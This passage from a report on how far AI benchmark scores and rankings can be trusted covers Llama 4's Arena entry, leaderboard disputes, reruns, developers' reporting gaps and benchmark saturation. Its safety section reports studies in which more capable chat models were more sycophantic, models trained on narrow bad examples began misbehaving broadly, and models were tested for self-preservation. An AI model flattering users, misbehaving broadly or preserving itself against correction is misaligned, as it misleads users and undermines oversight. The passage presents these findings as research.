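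The gain grows slowly with the number of copies, so going from 27 to 50 adds only a quarter of a standard error. The amount of data has a much larger effect, since four times as many questions or votes halve both the standard error and the gain.

Real variants also differ in quality, so a developer that tests 27 of them and publishes the best score benefits both from luck and from choosing a better variant. The published score doesn't show how much each contributed.

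### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as an academic project, is probably the best-known public ranking of chatbots. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into scores. A model with a 22-point lead should win about 53% of votes against its rival, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. The site, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, trains no models of its own, so it counts as independent.

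In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* put it just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had earned the score with what it called an "experimental chat version," not the model that people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth when Arena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

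In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. They then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference of 30 places. Meta had tuned one model for the Arena's voters and released a different one under nearly the same name.

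Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was about to launch his own startup and was critical of Meta generally, but this account fits what testers had already found.

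### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing on the site extended well beyond one model. They examined 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. They counted 27 unreleased variants from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested under anonymous labels between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for images. They found no private variants from academic labs. Developers could see each variant's score, release the one they preferred and leave the other scores unpublished.

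Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and others came from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. A company that competes on this independent leaderboard therefore helped write its main critique. The researchers disclose the Cohere affiliation and say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few votes.

To measure the benefit of multiple entries, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11. Identical copies would therefore differ by about 12 points on average, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. The researchers also submitted two different versions of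 a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other.

The paper's simulation of the same effect is its weakest part, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

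LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed this simulation. The operators said the original plot came from bell curves whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In the operators' own simulation, based on real Arena data, picking the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each added about 11 points. That fits the arithmetic above if the standard error is about 5 points, which is reasonable for that many votes. LMArena added that even this gain fades, because a released model keeps collecting new votes that played no part in its selection.

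The operators therefore have the stronger argument about luck alone, which adds perhaps 10 to 25 points, and only temporarily. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also argues that real differences between variants are not a problem, because part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model.

A developer that tries 27 variants and keeps the one Arena voters like best has fitted its model to those voters. New votes from similar people won't remove the advantage, because the model really is better at pleasing them. The selection also makes the score less useful to a buyer who wants to know how well the model reviews contracts. If another developer submits only one variant, the ranking partly reflects how much each developer tested.

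The two sides also disagree about who could do this. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It added that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Even if the same rules applied to everyone, some developers could have tested far more variants than others, especially if smaller developers didn't realise what the rules allowed.

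### Who gets the votes and prompts

The Arena also produces a huge supply of real requests and human judgments, which are valuable to developers. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Some of the difference came from how often the site showed each model. On their busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of votes, compared with at most 3.3% for models from the startup Reka.

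LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of votes, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The 8.8% covers only models released under fully open-source terms. Adding the other downloadable models brings the paper's total to 38.6%.

To measure the effect of Arena data, the researchers trained several versions of a model on different mixtures. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on a test called ArenaHard, while the version trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little, which suggests that the model had become better at Arena-style requests more than it had improved in general.

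LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a gain on the Arena itself. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its scores have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But that correlation is across different models, and training on one kind of data could break it. The size of any real advantage on the Arena is unknown.

### What the Arena changed

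Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every private result, cap the number of variants (at three at a time, for example), remove open and closed models at equal rates, show models to voters in a way that reduces uncertainty fastest, and list every model it removes. They had found that 205 of the 243 models had quietly almost disappeared from votes, while only 47 were on the official list of retired models.

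Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 Arena began giving extra weight to votes on models that appear less often, which also widened the published margins of error. Since September 18, 2025, if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena has marked that model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

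By October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addressed the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score at launch for a model not yet on general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. An earlier text of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, let developers choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. The October text no longer includes that permission.

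The Arena has not adopted the central recommendation. Developers may still test several variants of an unreleased model, receive the scores privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. The Arena also still gives them conversation data from those tests to help them improve their models. The "preliminary" label addresses lucky scores, which new votes will correct, but readers still can't see how many variants a developer tried before choosing one.

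### Epoch AI's rerun of GPQA Diamond

Despite these cases, the best direct check found no statistically significant differences between developers' own scores and independent ones. Epoch AI took the strongest model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, with the score from its own run. No difference in either direction was larger than one standard error of Epoch AI's score, and the threshold for statistical significance was about two.

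One of the eight doesn't really belong in a test of developers' honesty, because Mistral had published no GPQA score for Mistral Large and Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. The other seven are below.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
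| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch found, and the average difference is 1.1 points. If the seven errors are independent, that average has a standard error of about 1.0, so the data are consistent with anything from an average understatement of 0.9 points to an average inflation of about 3 points. Even if each developer's score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so the results only weakly suggest inflation.

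The test could also miss substantial inflation. A single model failed only if its gap exceeded 3.9 points for Grok 4, or 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1 or DeepSeek R1. For an 80% chance of detection, a score had to be inflated by at least 5.6 to 9 points, depending on the model. Pooling all seven models lowers this to an average of about 3 points. If every developer ran the benchmark a few times and reported its best run, adding a point or two, this comparison would probably not detect it. The top three models in the table are within two points of each other.

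Comparing Epoch's runs with the developers' question by question would be a sharper test and could show whether the 1.1-point difference is real. Epoch's standard errors are about as large as one would expect if the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond were a random sample from a much larger pool. But Epoch and the developers used the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy or hard set would move both scores together. The question-by-question comparison would remove most of that noise, but developers would have to publish their models' individual answers.

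GPQA Diamond also gives developers little freedom in how they run it, because it is a multiple-choice test that needs no elaborate harness. Developers' scores have differed more from independent ones on tests that allow more freedom. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's and Epoch's scores for R1-0528 were more than 24 points apart, and on FrontierMath, OpenAI and Epoch published different scores for o3. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA score held up when Epoch checked it, but in the same year Meta entered a different version of the model in the Arena.

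A broader search for inflation also found little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a statistical model to place many AI models on a single scale of ability, even if they took different tests. It estimated abilities once from nine benchmarks that it classed as ones developers optimise for, and again from ten that it classed as ones they do not. If developers had been gaming the first group, their models should have looked stronger there. The two sets of estimates did not differ much more than estimates from random splits of the benchmarks, so the paper reports no statistically significant evidence of gaming or strategic reporting. With 19 benchmarks, it too could have missed a small effect, but large and routine inflation of published scores looks unlikely.

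### What developers leave out

A rerun can check only published scores. To find gaps in reporting, Reuel and colleagues read 186 reports that developers had published alongside new models and 248 sources that appeared later, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They found that developers reported on social impacts in much less detail than outsiders did.

Each report got a score from 0 to 3 on each of seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Ignoring a topic scored 0, a vague assurance such as "we check for bias" scored 1, a concrete result with little explanation scored 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret properly scored 3. The scale measures how much a report discloses, so a badly designed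 test could earn full marks if it was described thoroughly.

Changes in developers' reporting over time are more revealing than the gap between developers and outsiders, because part of that gap comes from how the study chose its sources. Developers' average score on environmental costs fell from 2.25 across four models in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 across eleven in the third quarter of 2025. Meta described its tests for bias in detail when it released OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reporting by Google and Anthropic declined in similar ways, so all three companies largely stopped providing information they had shown they could report.

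Ten interviews with people at companies and nonprofits that build models help explain why. One person at a company said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay." Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Several interviewees complained that good tests for these topics don't exist or that they lacked the staff to run them.

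Commercial motives don't fully explain the gaps in reporting, since companies and nonprofits had the same average score, 0.56, in reports published with new models. Universities that released models did somewhat better, at 0.77, and government bodies did worse, at 0.36.

Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows how much electricity the training used or what it paid its data labellers. Only 8% of the developers' reports included any information on labelling and moderation work, and third parties added almost nothing.

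Published capability scores can rarely be checked against a second source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score, usually an outside source such as a leaderboard. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of pairings on agentic benchmarks (which test models that carry out tasks on their own), 12.5% on general benchmarks, and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

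In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. This count doesn't measure how often developers exaggerated, because it includes differences in either direction, the threshold doesn't account for chance, and people may be more inclined to retest a score they find suspicious.

Different settings could explain many of the disagreements, but most of the settings are missing. For 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the developers' entries contained none. Some details may exist in documents that the collection's software failed to read. No entry for an agentic benchmark recorded the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent, even though these are the benchmarks where the harness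 matters most and developers are most often the only source.

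## Whether model rankings survive a new test

Buyers who can't rely on exact scores may still be able to rely on the order of the models. A harder test lowers every score, but the best model can still come first. The order changes only if the new test lowers some models' scores more than others', or if two models' scores were so close that their original order was due to chance.

### Measuring a change of order

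The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. For each model, take the difference d between its places on the two tests and square it. With n models and no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Σd² is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If the top two of five models swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Because the differences are squared, one model that moves three places lowers ρ as much as nine models that each move one place.

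Some researchers prefer Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.5 means that the tests put three pairs out of four in the same order. *Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes calling a benchmark's average tau with others in its field high if it is above 0.7 and low if it is below 0.4. Tau is usually lower than ρ on the same data, so their values can't be compared directly.

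Neither measure accounts for how far apart the scores are, but the order of two models is easier to predict when the gap is larger. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid some of the scores in a large table of models and benchmarks and predicted them from the rest. The predictions put two models in the right order 88.0% of the time when their true scores were at least two points apart, and 92.1% of the time when the gap was at least five. Accuracy was lower when near-ties were included.

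### The ImageNet replication

The classic evidence that rankings survive comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that university researchers introduced in 2009, and developers of image-recognition models competed on it for most of the next decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to the same website at around the same time and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. They then tested a decade's worth of models on 10,000 new images.

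Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order barely changed. AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. The model in first place fell to third and the one in fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images. A straight line describes the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

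Models that scored 80% and 75% on the old test would therefore score about 69% and 63% on the new one.

The drop is too large to be chance, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is only about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, they could almost exactly reproduce the original scores. If the drop had come from researchers adjusting their models to the same test images for years, the newest models should have lost the most. But the better models, usually the newer ones, lost slightly less, as shown by the line's slope of more than 1.

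The replication suggests that model rankings carry over to a new test better than scores do. Although a careful team followed the original instructions, every model scored more than ten points lower on the new test. Differences are likely to be larger between benchmarks that share only a subject, so a lower score on one builder's benchmark is weak evidence about either the model or the builder.

### Hardt's case for rankings

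Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, builds a general argument on this result in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings of image models have carried over surprisingly well, so he regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. His most striking example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

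In that experiment, every design learned from the same images. Language model developers each choose their own training data and usually keep it secret. This is Hardt's first reason for doubting that rankings are still as stable, since a worse model may rank higher because it "simply crammed better for the test."

The developers of Soofi S trained the model on practice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and distinguish it from contamination. They don't regard it as misconduct, but it can put a model ahead of an equally able one whose developer didn't do so.

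Hardt's second reason is that language-model benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking, and no method of combining rankings is perfect. Suppose a leaderboard ranks two models by their average place on five tasks. Model A comes first on three tasks and model B on two, so A leads with an average place of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Now add a weak model, C, that comes last on A's three tasks but places between B and A on the other two. A's average place worsens to 1.8, B's remains 1.6, and B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Averaging raw scores avoids this problem but gives the most influence to the tasks with the widest spread of scores.

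Rankings also depend on the mix of questions in a test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly assembled 1,000-question tests from a large pool. Some tests used questions drawn at random, some sampled them by subject, and the rest matched the mix of questions in either Chatbot Arena or another benchmark, MixEval. The broad order of models could stay the same while individual models changed places, including at the top. Any benchmark builder, whether a developer or an outsider, can therefore influence a ranking through the choice of questions, even if each question is fair.

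### Giving every model the same preparation

If unequal preparation causes the disagreement, equal preparation should reduce it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They ran every model as it was, then trained a separate copy of it on each benchmark's practice questions and tested that copy on the benchmark's test questions. This produced 1,464 trained copies.

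Before the extra training, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they ranked roughly one pair of models in four in opposite orders. Afterwards it was 0.76, or about one pair in eight. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, was the biggest outlier, and its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

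Zhang and colleagues argue that models' differing strengths in subjects such as mathematics and medicine don't fully explain why rankings differ, because even benchmarks on the same subject disagreed. The two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of 0.55 before the extra training and 0.84 after it. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from preparation, although the remaining eighth of pairs could reflect real differences in skill.

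Giving every model the same extra training before a test makes the ranking less useful to someone choosing a finished chatbot. In one of the paper's rankings, Google's Gemma-2-9B came first and the version trained to follow instructions came 17th before the extra training. Afterward, they ranked first and second. The procedure had largely erased the effect of the instruction training, which is part of what a chatbot's customers pay for. Zhang and colleagues say their ranking measures potential, which is useful to someone who will adapt a model, and they recommend ordinary testing to judge whether a model is ready to use.

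The experiment also covered only models of up to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and many newer benchmarks have no practice questions to train on. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses the second problem with a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need them. This method brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together and preserved the order on two whose rankings already agreed. But both methods require modifying the model, which some commercial developers make difficult, so outsiders can't readily apply either to the models most people use.

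### FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0

Cognition, the maker of Devin, trains models and writes a benchmark for them. It built its SWE-2 model by further training Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Cognition, *Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). Its FrontierCode benchmark tests whether an agent's code is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution scores zero if it fails any grading criterion marked "blocking".

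In October 2026 Cognition replaced version 1.1 of its FrontierCode benchmark with a harder version. The new reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists eight models' scores on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 (place) | Version 2.0 (place) | Points lost | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 (1) | 45.5 (1) | 9.1 | 0 |
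| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 (2) | 42.8 (2) | 10.5 | 0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 (3) | 23.9 (6) | 26.1 | 9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 (4) | 28.6 (3) | 19.0 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 (5) | 26.3 (4) | 21.2 | 1 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 (6) | 24.3 (5) | 22.7 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 (7) | 17.7 (8) | 26.5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 (8) | 19.3 (7) | 24.6 | 1 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 14, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − (6 × 14)/(8 × 63), or 0.83. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, accounts for most of the disagreement.

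Eight models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If they were a random sample of models, the data would be consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.97. The result also depends heavily on which models are included, since it is 0.66 for the top six alone and 0.96 for all the models except SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) gives both scores for seven more models. Adding them raises the correlation to 0.92, even though SWE-2 now falls from third to eighth. Four of the added models score far below the rest on both versions, and such large gaps raise a correlation.

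Scores also fell much less evenly than they did on the new ImageNet images. The top two models lost about 10 points and the others lost 19 to 27. Some of the middle rankings mean very little, because Grok, Gemini and Muse Wonder were within 0.6 points of each other on version 1.1, and SWE-2 finished only 0.4 points behind fifth place on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5's score on version 2.0 rose by 1.8 points between Cognition's October and November tables, so a gap of 0.4 could easily disappear.

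SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3, the model it started from, was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. That lead should have shrunk if Cognition's training had helped only on the old tasks, as SWE-2's fall might suggest. There is some reason to suspect such tuning, since *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes applying the same principles of good software engineering to the benchmark and to the training of an earlier model.

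SWE-2's rank also fell on the newer version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that Cognition didn't write. Among seven models that Cognition compared in September, SWE-2 came first on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 92.8% but fourth on the much harder Terminal-Bench 4 with 27.3%, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's 57.9%. The more likely explanation is therefore that SWE-2 keeps up with the leading models on easier work and falls behind on harder work, although tuning to both of the older tests could have produced the same pattern.

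To its credit, Cognition published the side-by-side scores in its announcement of the new version, when it could have left out the comparison. But it also ran the tests, so nobody outside the company has confirmed the fall or the original third place. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard and notes that different models ran in different harnesses.

### Rankings from different builders

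We found no study that isolates how who builds a benchmark affects model rankings. When Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, models from all seven developers stayed in the same order, but the rerun changed only who ran the test, not who built it. We also found no published correlation between developers' own tables and an independent index. Such a figure would be hard to interpret if developers had entered specially tuned versions of their models, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena.

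*Introducing SWE-2.1* (Cognition, 2026) allows a rough check for bias, because it gives eight models' scores on Cognition's own benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, and on four other coding benchmarks. If FrontierCode had an unusual bias, it should rank the models differently from the others. Its rank correlations with the other four average 0.63, compared with 0.64 for Terminal-Bench 4.1 and about 0.56 for ProgramBench and SWE Marathon. SWE-Atlas QA averages only 0.16, largely because GPT-6.2 Sol came last on it and in the top three on every other benchmark.

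Cognition's models don't do noticeably better on the company's own benchmark either. SWE-2.1, the successor to SWE-2, ranks fourth on FrontierCode 2.0 and fourth or fifth on each of the other four benchmarks. It scored 17.2 points higher than SWE-2 on FrontierCode, but 22 to 27 points higher on three of the other four. These comparisons would probably reveal a large bias toward Cognition's own models, but they would miss a small one. Cognition also chose which benchmarks and rivals to include.

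### Safety rankings

Safety rankings can be stable too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used 13 training datasets to rank models by their susceptibility to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more widely. The average rank correlation between pairs of datasets was 0.80, and leaving out any one dataset hardly changed the overall order. However, the correlation between one mathematical dataset and one medical dataset was only 0.33. A hospital that relied on the overall ranking could therefore choose a model that is unusually susceptible when trained on bad medical examples.

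A ranking can also stay the same across tests that all measure the wrong thing. Students who do well on one written driving exam will probably do well on the next, but neither exam measures whether they speed. Similarly, a model can rank first on every test of ethical knowledge because it has more information and interprets questions more accurately, regardless of how it behaves when a user pressures it.

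Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how common this was. They combined 12 tests of general ability into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between the models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the models' scores on many safety benchmarks, where higher always meant safer.

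| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

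The capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 general tests, so a typical one would have a correlation of about 0.84 with the score (the square root of 0.708). ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore tracked general ability about as closely as a typical general test did. A developer could train a bigger model and advertise its higher ETHICS score as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing." The negative figures are more worrying for users because they mean the more capable chat models were more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear.

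Independent benchmarks can also correlate highly with capability, as ETHICS did, which university researchers wrote. Anthropic's Discrim-Eval had a low correlation. Two benchmarks can't establish a pattern, and a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero.

The models in that study are now old, but a newer study found a similar overlap. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, such as sycophancy, protection of privacy and acceptance of correction. Many scenarios lasted several turns and put the model under pressure. In one, a user with a flawed business plan cites experience at a startup accelerator to get the model to withdraw its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the replies from 1 to 5.

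Models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on the others. A single underlying score, which Petrova and Burden call a general alignment factor, accounted for 60.2% of the variation, and the next most important factor accounted for 7.8%. The clearest exception was self-preservation. Its relationship with the general factor was slightly negative (−0.11), which is too weak to show whether better-aligned models are more or less inclined to preserve themselves. Petrova and Burden take it to mean that these models are less inclined to do so, but 5 is the best grade on their scale, so a negative relationship would seem to suggest the opposite.

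The general factor correlated at 0.72 with Epoch AI's capabilities index across the 19 models that had both scores. Capability could therefore account for about half the variation in the factor (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Petrova and Burden emphasise the other half, but some of that must be measurement error. They acknowledge that 24 models are few for an analysis of 37 behaviors, and that the factor may exist only because developers train for all these behaviors together.

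The shared grader is another possible cause, because a grader biased toward a certain style of answer would raise a model's scores on every behavior. Claude's grades matched people's fairly well in a check of 50 scenarios, with a rank correlation of 0.75. But Claude and the human raters rarely agreed on which specific failures had occurred.

Two safety rankings can agree almost entirely because both follow capability. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.70 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.80 with capability. The standard adjustment, called a partial correlation, estimates how closely the tests would agree among equally capable models:

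(0.70 − 0.80 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.80²) ≈ 0.17

A buyer choosing between two equally capable models would get very little help from the agreement between those tests.

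## How long benchmarks stay informative

A benchmark may rank models well for a year or two and then stop being useful. This can happen through saturation, when the best models' scores are so close that chance decides their order. It can also happen because many of the tasks turn out to be faulty. The two problems look alike in the scores, which rise more slowly and bunch together at the top.

### An index of saturation

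Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnation when the scores bunch together well below that limit, and a new kind of model may end it. Slides from the EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses a simpler rule and counts a benchmark as saturated once the best score passes 90%.

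Akhtar and colleagues' index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could produce:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores as fractions, n is the number of questions, and α controls how much extra questions reduce the noise. If the gap is tiny compared with the noise, R is close to 0 and the index S is close to 1. In the study, an index of at least 0.7 counts as high and at least 0.9 as very high.

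SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks and had a best score of 80.9% in early 2026. If the fifth model scored 78%, the result depends heavily on α.

| Step | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of tasks (500^α) | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the gap | 12.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Gap of 2.9 points, in standard errors | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| Saturation index | 0.94 (very high) | 0.28 (low) |

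In the usual formula for sampling error, α is 1, but Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to look unsaturated just because of their size. But this choice greatly exaggerates the noise in an ordinary benchmark. On 500 tasks, the study's test of statistical similarity would not distinguish a model that scores 80.9% from one that scores 60%, even though the gap is more than seven standard errors by the usual formula.

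Setting α to 1 causes a different problem, because the index can stay low even when models score close to 100%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The index is 0.92 with α at 0.5, but would be only 0.14 with α at 1. Chance errors are so small near 100% that even a one-point gap looks meaningful, and the formula has no term for the distance to a perfect score.

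With α at 0.5, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had a high or very high index, and 14 of those were very high. Raising α to 1 can only lower the index, so the count would probably fall. The study sorts benchmarks into five bands, and only 18.3% stayed in the same band after that change. Their ranking by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many have saturated.

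### Age, size and secrecy

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9% had a high saturation index, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included many benchmark properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects.

Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of questions, so the same scores give a lower index on a longer test. Writing longer tests is still good advice, because they can detect smaller differences between models.

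Multiple-choice benchmarks saturated about as much as those with open-ended answers. After adjusting for benchmark age, Akhtar and colleagues found no clear effect of citation count on saturation. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks saturated less than others of similar age, which lends some support to spending money on good questions.

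Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and they advise builders not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks were as likely to saturate as the others, there would still be about a 7% chance (0.52⁴) that none of the four had a high index, so even that result would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps. Even if secrecy prevents leaks, a private benchmark can still saturate as models improve.

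SWE-Bench Pro has public tasks and tasks from startups' private code. In September 2026, the best scores on Scale AI's own leaderboards were 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones, according to a page on the benchmark by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The private tasks leave more room for improvement, but they may just be harder.

The study recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, but not who built it. Another researcher could add that to the same data, since the sample includes both developer-built benchmarks, such as HumanEval and GSM8K, and independent ones, such as MMLU and the original SWE-bench. The sample would still favour successful benchmarks, because those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports. It leaves out benchmarks that developers ignored or never published.

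### Plateaus below a perfect score

A later reanalysis suggests that scores on some benchmarks permanently level off well below 100%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to benchmarks in coding, mathematics, question answering and writing. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but most had top scores well below the maximum. Natural Questions and QuAC, whose questions are often ambiguous, were also highly saturated with top scores well below the maximum.

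Majumdar explains this with a "reliability ceiling":

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

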